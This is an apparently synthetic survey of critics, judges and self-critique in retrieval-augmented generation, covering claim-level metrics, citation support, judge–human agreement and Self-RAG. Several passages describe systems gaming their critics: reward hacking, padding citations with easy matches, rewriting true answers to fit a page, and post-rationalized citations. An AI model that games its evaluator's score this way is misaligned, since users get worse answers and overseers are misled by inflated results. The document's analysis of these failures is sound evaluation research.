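# Verification and self-critique in retrieval-augmented systems: gains in accuracy and faithfulness, and overfitting to the critic

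## Retrieved documents, answers and critics

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions with passages from a document collection or the web placed in its input. Search assistants and research tools built on language models commonly work this way. Many also have a critic, a component that assesses the passages, the draft or individual statements in it, and triggers a change. Developers add critics to make answers more reliable, but reliability includes both accuracy and faithfulness, and a critic can improve one while damaging the other.

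### From question to cited answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and stored each passage as a vector, a list of numbers representing its content. The system turned each question into a vector too and fetched the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with it (roughly, the passages closest to the question in content). A language model then received the question with each of the top few passages separately. The probability of an answer y to a question x was a weighted sum over those passages z, p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z), so passages that matched the question better counted for more. A simpler practice is to paste the passages together into one input, which Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi (2026) describe as typical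 in *Engineering the RAG Stack*.

The system receives a query, retrieves passages and then drafts an answer. Citations link statements in the draft to passages. Either the model writes them as it writes the answer, or a later step adds them to the finished text; *VeriCite* (2025) calls these intrinsic and extrinsic attribution. A citation added later can show that support for a statement exists, but not where the model got the statement.

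In the simplest systems, these steps run once, in a fixed order. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out that the model in such a pipeline cannot pause to request missing information, so the faults of a poor search carry over into the answer. In the systems they call agentic, the language model chooses at each step whether to search (and with which words), reason over what it has, call some other tool, or stop and answer.

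Even after a good search, a model may not use the retrieved documents faithfully, as *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) points out. It can instead answer from the knowledge stored in its weights, its "parametric memory". Lewis and colleagues noticed that their system sometimes gave the right answer when no retrieved passage contained it.

### True of the world, or supported by the page

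An answer is accurate if what it says is true, and faithful if the retrieved passages support it. The literature has no settled vocabulary for this distinction. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) separates factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination, but in other papers "hallucination" alone may mean either.

In an invented example, a user asks how large a drug trial was and when it closed. The system retrieves one page from a trial register, which gives 412 patients and a closing date of 3 March 2024. The page is out of date. After its last edit, the sponsor kept the same 412 patients under observation for another six months, and the trial closed on 3 September. A press notice about the extension was in the model's training data. The system might give any of these answers.

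| Answer (invented) | Does the page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "The trial had 412 patients." | Yes | Yes |
| "The trial closed on 3 March 2024." | Yes | No, the page is outdated |
| "The trial closed on 3 September 2024." | No, it comes from the model's memory | Yes |
| "The trial had 640 patients." | No | No |

Checking either property gives the same result for the two answers about size, but different results for the two about the date. A critic that correctly compares answers with the page will accept the March date and reject the September one.

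Faithfulness still matters. Someone who asks what the register or a contract says wants an answer from the retrieved text, not from the model's memory. Users can also check a supported answer by opening the page, which they can't do when the answer comes from memory. *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes a method that weighs the retrieved text against the model's memory based on what the user asked for.

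Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) state the distinction formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, for benchmark questions that come with a reference answer. An answer fails their faithfulness criterion if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. It fails their factual criterion only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is false. The criteria therefore give different results for an answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, such as the country where a trial ran. The factual criterion still counts contradicting the reference as an error, which is sensible when the reference is a benchmark's answer key. A retrieved page does not have that authority. If the register page replaced the answer key, the September date would fail both criteria even though it is true.

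A claim here is one statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. Splitting an answer into claims can be hard because a citation may be attached to only part of a claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about emperor penguins with a citation on the single word "tallest". A checker has to reconstruct the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, before checking it.

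Wallat and colleagues also use "faithful" in a stricter sense than the one above. For them, a citation is faithful only if the passage is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal influence on it. Suppose the model wrote the figure of 412 from memory, then cited the register page because the number matched. They call this post-rationalization. The answer is still faithful in the ordinary sense because the page supports it. A critic given only the finished text cannot distinguish it from an answer the model took from the page.

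### Critics, judges and self-critique

A judge is the model that scores a system's answers in an evaluation. A critic may do exactly the same work, reading an answer and some passages and giving a verdict, but its verdict changes the system's output, whereas a judge's is reported as a result. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes two modes for judges, scoring one answer against set criteria and choosing the better of two answers. Critics can also work in either mode. According to *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), evaluators use language models as judges because they are cheap and fast and can write out a rationale.

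Self-critique is a model's criticism of its own answer. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual cycle in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*. The model writes a response, then feedback on it, then a refined version. Some methods skip the feedback and ask directly for a better response. Intrinsic self-correction is self-critique and revision without outside information, such as documents, tools or correct answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that outside information is excluded because an improvement that came from external feedback does not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

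A critic in a RAG system usually has the retrieved passages in its input, which puts it outside the definition of intrinsic self-correction, though sometimes only just. Kamoi and colleagues ask whether the model has the same information when correcting as it had when writing. By that test, a model that drafts from five passages and then rereads the same five is still correcting itself intrinsically. If it runs a new search, it may have new evidence. Applying findings about rereading the same passages to systems that search again therefore requires some argument.

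Developers also choose what to use as the critic. The easiest option is to prompt the model that wrote the draft again, but if the wrong closing date is stored in the model's weights, it is still there during the check.

A critic from another model family might not share the error. Microsoft uses two families in Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes reports from the web and a user's work files. With the Critique option, available through a preview programme, OpenAI's GPT generates the report, and Anthropic's Claude reviews its structure, its completeness and the citations behind key statements before delivery. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the post that announced the feature, presents this as separating generation from evaluation. It is unclear how separate the two are. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) discuss judges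 that favour text from their own model and warn that using a different family for evaluation may not remove the bias, because the families train on overlapping text, a concern that also applies to critics.

The remaining option is a small classifier, a model trained for one decision, that outputs a number. In a common design, the classifier takes the passage as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. The claim fails if that probability is below some threshold, perhaps 0.5. The classifier takes so little compute that it can run on every sentence. But it checks the claim only against the passage, so, as Valjakka and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish an unsupported claim that is true from one that is false. For example, the September date and the 640 patients both fail in the same way when checked against the register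 page.

### Where a critic acts and what it changes

A critic can act as early as the step between search and drafting, discarding passages before the model reads them. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to set a cut-off that holds the error rate near a chosen level. The system keeps only passages with a high chance of coming from the correct source. If the critic wrongly discards a passage, later checks of the draft against the remaining passages will not reveal the loss.

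A critic can also work while the model is writing. Kamoi and colleagues call this generation-time correction, in which the model gets feedback on an intermediate step before building later steps on it. But the critic then has to assess fragments, and a fragment may look unsupported only because the model has not yet written the sentence that explains it.

Checking the finished answer avoids that problem and requires no access to the writing process, so a developer can add such a critic to almost any system. Researcher's Critique and the other half of Geissler and colleagues' system both work at this stage. In the latter, a trained classifier estimates how consistent the final answer is with the retrieved text.

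At all three of these points, the critic's verdict affects one answer at a time. In training, the verdict is used as a reward. The model writes many answers, the critic scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for instance, concerns rewarding faithful reasoning in RAG. The developer may remove the critic after training, and the model will still write in the way the critic scored highly.

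Outside training, a verdict can lead to one of five actions. Go back to the invented trial, and suppose that the draft has the true September date and the critic reports a mismatch with the page. The system can then

- keep the sentence, perhaps with a warning, so that the user gets a true date without support;
- delete it, and leave half of the question unanswered;
- rewrite it to agree with the page, which turns a true answer into a false one with a perfectly good citation;
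- search again, in the hope of finding a newer page;
- decline to answer, which withholds a true date but asserts nothing false.

Only the new search can retrieve evidence for the September date. Of the five, the rewrite is the worst for the user, yet it raises the faithfulness score the most.

### Two doubts about critics

Nothing malfunctioned in that example, since the critic compared a date with a page and correctly found that they differed. But critics in general may catch many errors and still miss the ones that matter. Comparing the answer with the passages more carefully will not help if the source is outdated, the search missed the decisive passage, or the critic and the model that wrote the answer have learned the same mistake.

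The other doubt is that the system may come to serve the critic's criteria instead of the user. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer that shows how this could happen. Asked how long a character in *The Choice* spends in a coma, a system gave an answer with citations on "novel" and on the title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months", the information the user wanted. Common citation measures average over all the citations in an answer, so easy citations like these can skew the result. If a developer keeps whichever prompt scores best with a critic that averages in the same way, or a training run rewards that score, easy citations will multiply and the score will rise without any gain for the user.

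A system overfits to the critic when the critic's score rises more than real accuracy or faithfulness does, or rises while they fall. The same failure is called reward hacking when the score is a reward the model is optimized to increase. An evaluation is circular when the judge shares its model, prompts or criteria with the system it scores.

Circularity makes overfitting hard to notice, since a judge that uses the critic's criteria will count gains on those criteria as real improvements. Dietz and colleagues illustrate this with BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If one defined the ten documents that BM25 ranks highest as the relevant ones, BM25 would score perfectly, but nobody would accept that as a test. They add that with language models, evaluation can become circular by accident, because a system may absorb parts of an evaluator's method through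 its training data or through shared heuristics, even when their builders worked independently.

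## Measuring accuracy, faithfulness and the critic itself

A program can score a one-word answer with almost no human judgment, but to score a page of prose, evaluators must first decide what counts as one statement, what evidence to check it against and how much an omission matters. These choices can determine whether the same critic looks useful or harmful.

### Short answers

*Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025) reviews 63 articles on RAG evaluation and gives the example of a question about the capital of Switzerland, with the reference answer "Bern". Exact match compares the system's answer with that string, usually after putting both in lower case and removing punctuation, so "bern." passes but "The capital is Bern" fails. A looser version checks only whether the answer contains the reference string. It accepts "The capital is Bern", but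 also "Zurich, though many people think it is Bern".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judge as A Judge* that string matching is unfair to answers that are long or that paraphrase the right answer. The usual remedy is to give a model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. Such a grader can recognise a paraphrase, but its verdicts can change with the wording of its prompt.

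String metrics and model graders do not always favour the same system. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama3-8B, to write RAG answers, once with string metrics as the reward and once with an ordinary language model as the grader. Both versions averaged 63.63 over six tests, but their results on individual tests differed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents, the version trained on string metrics had an accuracy of 37.0%, against 32.8% for the other. On a dialogue test graded by a model, the version trained on string metrics scored 82.7 and the other 88.3. The tests differ in content as well as in marking, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

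High accuracy also doesn't show that a model used the retrieved passages. Brehme and colleagues note that the most popular test sets use public knowledge, which a model may have learned in training. If it answers from that knowledge and ignores the passages, a critic of those passages will have little effect on its answers.

An evaluation should count declined answers separately from right and wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. A developer adds a critic that makes the system decline 30 of them, 18 that it would have got wrong and 12 that it would have got right, which leaves 58 right and 12 wrong. Accuracy over all questions falls from 70% to 58%, while accuracy over answered questions rises from 70% to 83%. Which system is better depends on how much an error matters. If a right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts w points and a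 declined answer scores zero, the original system scores 70 − 30w and the new one 58 − 12w, so the critic improves the score only when w is above two thirds. Readers can do this calculation only if the evaluation reports all three counts.

The way declined requests are counted can greatly change published comparisons. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked each fact in machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests, and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, declined 0.5%. Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in the biographies ChatGPT wrote and 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's. If declined requests are scored as zero, the figures fall to 50.0% and 42.3%, which cuts ChatGPT's lead by about half. Both models are now outdated, but the same calculation applies to any system whose critic can decline requests.

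### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography can be mostly right, so a single verdict on the whole text throws away most of the information. Min and colleagues found that even single sentences were often mixed: 40% of ChatGPT's contained both supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and gave every fact its own verdict. For a response y with a list of atomic facts A, and a knowledge source C, the score is

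f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / |A|.

A model's FActScore is the share of facts in each answer that the source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answers. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, makes the same assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy them fairly well. Retrieved passages may not, because one page can give a trial's closing date as March and another as September.

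Human checking cost about $4 per biography, which was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues also automated it. One model splits the text into facts, a retriever finds Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a second model uses the passages to label the fact true or false. Without retrieved passages, ChatGPT estimated InstructGPT's score at 82.1%, almost twice the annotators' 42.5%. With the passages, its estimate was 47.6%.

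The experiment also showed that a checker can produce accurate totals even when it is less accurate on individual facts. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts as supported. A small LLaMA model, combined with a second statistical check, made more mistakes on individual facts, but they largely cancelled out, and its totals were closer to the annotators' for two of the three systems. That may be enough for ranking models, but it doesn't help a critic that deletes individual claims.

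SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE extracts claims by splitting the text with a prompt taken from FActScore, rewriting each claim to replace vague references such as "his film", and dropping claims that are not worth checking. A model then compares the remaining claims with the search results.

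Song and colleagues objected that SAFE still treats nearly everything in a text as a factual claim, including opinions and personal anecdotes. It also splits sentences too finely. It extracted separate claims from one sentence about Longwood House: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Such overlap changes the score. An answer with one true and one false statement has a precision of 0.50, but if the extractor turns the true statement into four overlapping claims, precision rises to 0.80.

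Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, works through a text sentence by sentence, using the neighbouring sentences as context, and extracts only claims about events or states that someone could verify. Annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. That margin probably slightly overstates VeriScore's advantage, because the annotators were looking for lists with the least unverifiable content and the comparison left out SAFE's last step, which discards claims. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and collects up to ten results. A model reads their titles and snippets and marks the claim as supported only if every part of it has support.

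VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so a claim that fails may still be true. When annotators checked 320 extracted claims against the search results, they found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and only 2.8% contradicted. One claim, about Japanese people who encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, failed because no search snippet mentioned both the tigers and the period. Long claims that connect two facts are especially likely to fail this way, since a snippet seldom states the connection.

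The same procedure can measure accuracy or faithfulness, depending on the evidence. VeriScore approximates accuracy when it uses the open web as evidence, but it measures faithfulness if an evaluator gives it only the passages the system retrieved.

Claim-by-claim checking is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that checking an average response, with 14 sentences and 23 claims, takes about 100 seconds and roughly 60 model or search calls, 23 of them searches. Evaluators can run these checks overnight, but users won't wait that long for an answer, so a critic in a live system often has to be faster than the judge that assesses it. Evaluators can also keep the same procedure and use a stronger checking model, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) does by running VeriScore with GPT-5.

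### What deletion does to a score

Precision alone rewards short answers. FActScore does not penalise a model for writing fewer facts or declining often, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting it with the share of declined prompts and the average number of facts. In their data, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37.

F1@K, which SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted, builds the number of facts into the score. If an answer has T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

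- precision is P = S/T;
- recall is R_K = min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks;
- F1@K = 2·P·R_K / (P + R_K), the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if S is 0.

If an answer has ten claims, eight of them supported, and K is 10, then precision, recall and F1@10 are all 0.80. A critic that deletes only the two unsupported claims raises precision to 1.00 and leaves recall at 0.80, for an F1@10 of 0.89. A critic that also deletes three supported claims gets the same precision, so precision alone doesn't distinguish the two. But its recall falls to 0.50 and its F1@10 to 0.67, below the score of the uncorrected draft.

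The result depends heavily on K.

| Answer | Precision | F1@5 | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 8 of 10 claims supported | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Two bad claims deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Three good claims deleted too | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

With K = 5, the clumsy critic gets a full score because the measure requires only five supported claims. With K = 20, even a perfect deletion barely raises the score, and only writing more can make it good.

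Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of task, as the median number of claims their extractor found in the responses of all the models they compared. K was 32 for one set of factual prompts and 11 for ordinary chat requests. *Only Say What You Know* describes K as the median number of supported claims, which cannot be larger and may be much smaller. Under either definition, adding a few models that make many claims can raise K and lower the other models' scores. F1@K scores from different evaluations are therefore comparable only if the evaluations used the same K.

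The measure also favours longer answers, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. In their comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5, the later one averaged 43.5 and the earlier one 56.0. They attribute the gap to recall, as the later version wrote about 9 sentences per response and the earlier one about 16. It is debatable whether the longer answers were better for readers. A developer who tunes a critic on F1@K should at least check that answer length has stayed about the same.

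### Nuggets

R_K counts any supported claim, including one that is true but irrelevant to the question, so an answer can reach full recall without the information the user wanted. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that may contain only correct facts, but reports her removal from the line of succession without explaining how she returned to it and became queen.

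Nugget-based evaluation addresses this by fixing in advance what a good answer should contain. The method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where assessors have used it since 2003. They read the relevant documents for a question and list the key facts, called nuggets, marking each as "vital" if a good answer must have it or "okay" if it is only useful. They then look for each nugget in each system's answer and accept paraphrases.

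Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated both steps for the RAG track of TREC 2024. Their tool had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, go through the relevant documents and update a list of up to 30 nuggets, label their importance, and keep the top 20. GPT-4o then marked each nugget as fully, partly or not supported by an answer. The main score, strict vital recall, is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports; partial support does not count. The paper gives a sample of four vital nuggets for a question on how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. One answer fully supported two of them, that the rulers captured and sold slaves and that their involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade. It partly supported the nugget on exchanging slaves for firearms and omitted the wars that rulers waged to take captives, so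 its strict vital recall on that sample is 2/4, or 0.50.

Recall of this kind has the opposite weakness to precision, since a system can raise it by writing everything it has found. Nugget density corrects for that by dividing the number of nuggets by the answer's length. An answer with six nuggets in 200 words has a density of 3 per 100 words. Padding it to 400 words without adding a nugget halves the density but leaves recall unchanged. TREC's RAG track uses a blunter control, a limit of 400 words. Neither recall nor density shows whether an answer also contains false sentences, so a test of a critic needs claim precision as well.

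Another weakness is that a nugget can appear in an answer whose cited sources do not support it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which deals with longer reports, counts a nugget only if the sentence containing it is grounded in its citations. The final score is the harmonic mean of nugget coverage and sentence support. A critic can therefore remove an unsupported sentence without lowering the report's nugget coverage.

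### What a citation proves

Citation support is faithfulness measured on the passages that the answer cites. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) scores each pair of a sentence and its cited passage as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for no support. Weighted precision divides the total score by the number of citations, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences. In the paper's example of a three-sentence answer, one sentence has a citation that partially supports it, one has a citation that fully supports it, and one has no citation. Precision is therefore (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.50.

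A system can protect its citation precision by not citing where it is unsure. In the human assessments of the 2024 track, one run based on GPT-4o had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.45, which means many of its sentences carried no citation. The run with the highest precision, 0.79, cited a source for every sentence, but its answers averaged fewer than five sentences, and citation scores don't measure what an answer leaves out.

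To save labour, the assessors checked only the first citation of each sentence, so later citations could be wrong without affecting the score. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* uses a stricter rule, counting a sentence as supported only when each of its citations supports it independently. This rule penalises sentences that combine facts from two pages when neither page is sufficient alone.

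A model can get a perfect citation score without having used the passages it cites, because it can write a statement from memory and then match a passage to it. In a 2024 study of these post-rationalized citations, Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in the causal sense, meaning that the model had not relied on the cited passage. This figure is an upper value from older systems, so it should not be used as an estimate for current ones.

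Testing whether a model used a retrieved page requires an intervention, such as changing the number of patients on the invented trial's register page from 412 to 512 and asking again. If the model still answers 412 and cites the page, the number came from somewhere else. A model that answers from memory and then finds supporting pages will look faithful to a critic as long as its memory is right. When the facts change, it may keep giving the old answer even if the retrieved pages are up to date.

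The presence of a citation is not a sign of quality. In biographies written by PerplexityAI, a search assistant, in 2023, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

### The critic as a detector

The measures so far assess answers. If people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported, one can also directly assess how well a critic detects the unsupported ones. The critic's recall is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are right. (These are separate from the precision and recall of an answer.) Its false alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags.

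Many critics output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for flagging a claim. Raising the entailment probability a claim needs to pass from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the critic flag more claims, so it catches more unsupported ones but also raises more false alarms. A ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, often written AUROC, is the probability that the critic ranks a randomly chosen unsupported claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing critics before anyone has picked a threshold, but users of a deployed critic are affected only by its recall and false alarm rate at the chosen threshold.

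They also experience the base rate, the share of claims that are unsupported to begin with. Suppose that 10% are, and that the critic catches 85% of them with a false alarm rate of 15%. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are unsupported and the critic flags 85. It also flags 135 of the 900 supported claims. That makes 220 flags, of which 85 are right, or about 39%. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false alarm rate f,

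precision of the flags = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

When the base rate of errors is 30%, the same critic's flags are right 71% of the time, but at 2% they are right only 10% of the time, even if the critic's AUROC stays the same. So a critic that worked well with a weak model may do mostly harm after the developer switches to a better one.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged claims. If it runs a new search, the 135 false alarms waste some time. If it deletes the claims, 780 remain, of which 15 are unsupported, and claim precision rises from 90% to 98%. However, F1@10 can still fall. If the 1,000 claims came from 100 answers of ten claims each, the average answer started with nine supported claims out of ten, for an F1@10 of 0.90. After deletion, it has 7.65 out of 7.8, and an answer with those average counts scores about 0.86. The score falls even though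 the critic removed most of the errors, because F1@10 also depends on how many supported claims an answer contains.

RAGTruth, a widely used dataset for detectors, contains answers that language models wrote from supplied text. Human annotators marked the passages in these answers that the text contradicts or fails to support. Detectors can be scored on whether they identify the answers that contain such passages, or on whether they locate the passages themselves, which is harder. If one claim in ten is unsupported and a detector flags a different claim in the same answer, it is right about the answer but wrong about the claim. A critic that rejects whole answers may need only the first ability, but one that deletes or rewrites sentences needs the second. The base rate of unsupported claims in a test set also seldom matches the rate in use.

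A single summary score doesn't show these differences. In 2024, Song and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.841 on human-labelled claims for their best open verifier, a small Llama3 model they had trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. Here F1 combines the verifier's precision and recall, and many different pairs of values give the same score. TREC produced enough labelled data for a closer look. For 22 topics in the 2024 track, Thakur and colleagues publish labels from NIST's assessors and from GPT-4o on the same 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. We can use their totals to work out how GPT-4o would have performed as a critic, taking the assessors' labels as the truth.

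| GPT-4o label that triggers a flag | What the critic should catch | Flags that are right | Targets caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | Sentences with no support | 76% | 40% |
| No or partial support | Sentences with no support | 53% | 83% |
| No or partial support | Anything short of full support | 81% | 73% |

The first two rows show the same critic at two thresholds. At the cautious setting, three in four of its flags are right, but it misses most of the sentences whose citations the assessors rejected. The looser setting catches most of them but flags more than half of all sentences. The last row looks much better mainly because its target is more common, since the assessors considered 59% of the sentences less than fully supported. That rate would be too high for most products, and the same critic would have lower precision in a system with fewer bad citations.

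### How far model judges agree with people

The table treats the human labels as correct, which may overstate the assessors' accuracy. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label, out of three, for 56% of the pairs. Given how often each used each label, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is roughly 0.33 when calculated from the published totals. On 14 further topics, agreement was 72%, but the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, so they may sometimes have deferred to it.

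Most of the disagreement involved partial support, and GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors. Of the pairs the assessors marked as unsupported, it called 44% partly supported and 17% fully supported. Thakur and colleagues found that it sometimes gave partial credit to a passage that was on topic but contained none of the sentence's information, and that it could overlook information at the end of a sentence. The human assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and occasionally seemed to accept a sentence because they knew it was true, which confuses accuracy with faithfulness.

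Thakur and colleagues asked an independent person to relabel 537 of the disputed pairs. For the pairs that assessors had labelled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31% of the time. They take this as evidence that a model can be a reliable alternative to human assessment. The evidence is rather weak, because the sample consists only of disputes and one person made all the new judgements. This person labelled half of the pairs fully supported, while GPT-4o labelled about half partly supported and the assessors labelled 47% unsupported, so the third reader may have been more lenient than either. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors, which might mean that both models are right or that they tend to make the same mistakes.

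Judges do much better at ranking systems. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For support scores averaged over topics, tau between GPT-4o and the assessors was above 0.79, which means they agreed on the order of roughly nine pairs in ten. But GPT-4o scored support higher. Pooled over the 22 topics, its labels averaged 0.64 and the assessors' averaged 0.53. A support score of 0.64 from a model judge therefore doesn't show that a system is better than one that human assessors scored at 0.60.

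Nugget-based scoring shows a similar pattern. Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic scoring with a procedure in which assessors edited the machine's nuggets and marked the answers themselves. Tau for strict vital recall was 0.887 when they ranked systems by their averages over 36 topics, but averaged only 0.490 when they ranked systems on one topic at a time. Tau for the averages fell to 0.727 when they compared automatic scoring with scoring based on nuggets that assessors had written from scratch, for 20 topics. Some of that drop may be due to the smaller number of topics, and some to assessors' tendency to produce a similar list when they edit a machine's.

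Human work mattered most in preparing the list of nuggets. When Pradeep and colleagues kept the human-edited nuggets and used GPT-4o only for marking, the average tau on single topics rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Editing a list took about an hour per topic, compared with about two and a half hours to write one from scratch. An evaluator with a few days of expert time would therefore do better to spend it on the nuggets than on reading answers.

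GPT-4o judged nuggets more strictly than the assessors did, although it had been more lenient about citations. It marked only about two thirds of the nuggets that the assessors had found in the answers as fully supported. It often marked the others as partially supported, which earns nothing under strict scoring. A single correction for overly generous model judges would therefore not fix both measures. Pradeep and colleagues add that a different prompt or model might behave differently.

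GPT-4o is now several generations old, and evaluators have begun using newer models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation with longer, many-sided queries, in which the open model GPT-OSS 120B judges support and GPT-4.1 assigns nuggets. For the related task of grading how relevant the retrieved documents are, the track combined several models and compared the result with human grades on 22 queries. Again, agreement was close on the ranking of whole systems, with much more scatter on individual queries. Newer judges may well agree more closely with people, but confirming this requires comparing their labels with human ones. All of these figures describe ordinary use, and agreement can be lower when a developer has built the system around the judge's criteria.

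When averaged over many questions, a model judge's scores can probably show whether a system performs better with a critic than without one, provided the difference is not small. But the critic has to judge one sentence against one passage at a time, without the benefit of averaging. On that task, GPT-4o and trained assessors gave the same label little more than half the time.

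## Critique during retrieval and writing

A critic that acts before an answer is finished can change what the model reads and which sentence it writes next. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to include its own judgments of passages and sentences in the text it writes.

### How Self-RAG works

The model's vocabulary has extra entries, called reflection tokens, alongside the ordinary words. There are four types:

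- Retrieve: whether to search before the next sentence, go on without searching, or keep using a passage it already has.
- IsRel: whether a passage is relevant to the question.
- IsSup: whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all.
- IsUse: how useful the response is, from 1 to 5, whether or not it is true.

To teach a model these tokens, Asai and colleagues needed training text that already contained them. They prompted GPT-4 for about 4,000 to 19,000 labels of each type, then trained a separate critic, based on Llama 2 7B, to imitate GPT-4's choices. On held-out examples, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.5% of support labels, 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels. The quality of GPT-4's own labels is less certain because the researchers checked only 20 of each type. They agreed with 90% of the support labels they checked.

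The critic then annotated about 146,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Where it predicted that a search would help, a program retrieved passages and inserted one into the answer with the critic's labels. The program chose a relevant, supporting passage if it found one. Otherwise it inserted an unsuitable passage labelled as such, so the training text contained failures too. A second Llama 2 model, the writer, learned to predict the annotated text and could then produce the labels without the critic.

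In use, the writer starts each sentence by estimating whether to search. It searches if the probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 for most tests. It then writes one candidate sentence from each retrieved passage. For a question x, a passage d and the text so far y₍<t₎, the candidate yₜ scores

f(yₜ, d) = p(yₜ | x, d, y₍<t₎) + 1.0·s_rel + 1.0·s_sup + 0.5·s_use.

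The first term is the probability of the sentence itself. The others come from the probabilities of the reflection tokens:

- s_rel is the probability of "relevant" divided by that of "relevant" and "irrelevant" together;
- s_sup is the probability of full support plus half that of partial support, divided by the total for all three support tokens;
- s_use is the average usefulness rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

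The system keeps the two best partial answers after each sentence and continues from both. In the invented drug trial example, suppose it retrieves the outdated register page and a news page that discusses the trial but gives no closing date. When working with the news page, the writer fills in the true September date from memory.

| Part of the score (invented) | March date, from the register page | September date, from the news page |
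|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Support | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Usefulness, at half weight | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.35 | 1.80 |

The March date wins. If the weight on support were zero, the September date would win, 1.60 to 1.50. A developer can change these weights without retraining, but the scoring can only choose between sentences, not repair them.

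### What Self-RAG gained

The paper's most informative comparison is between its own system and a Llama 2 7B model, both now outdated. The second was trained on the same instructions and answers as the first, but without reflection tokens or passages, and was given passages only at test time.

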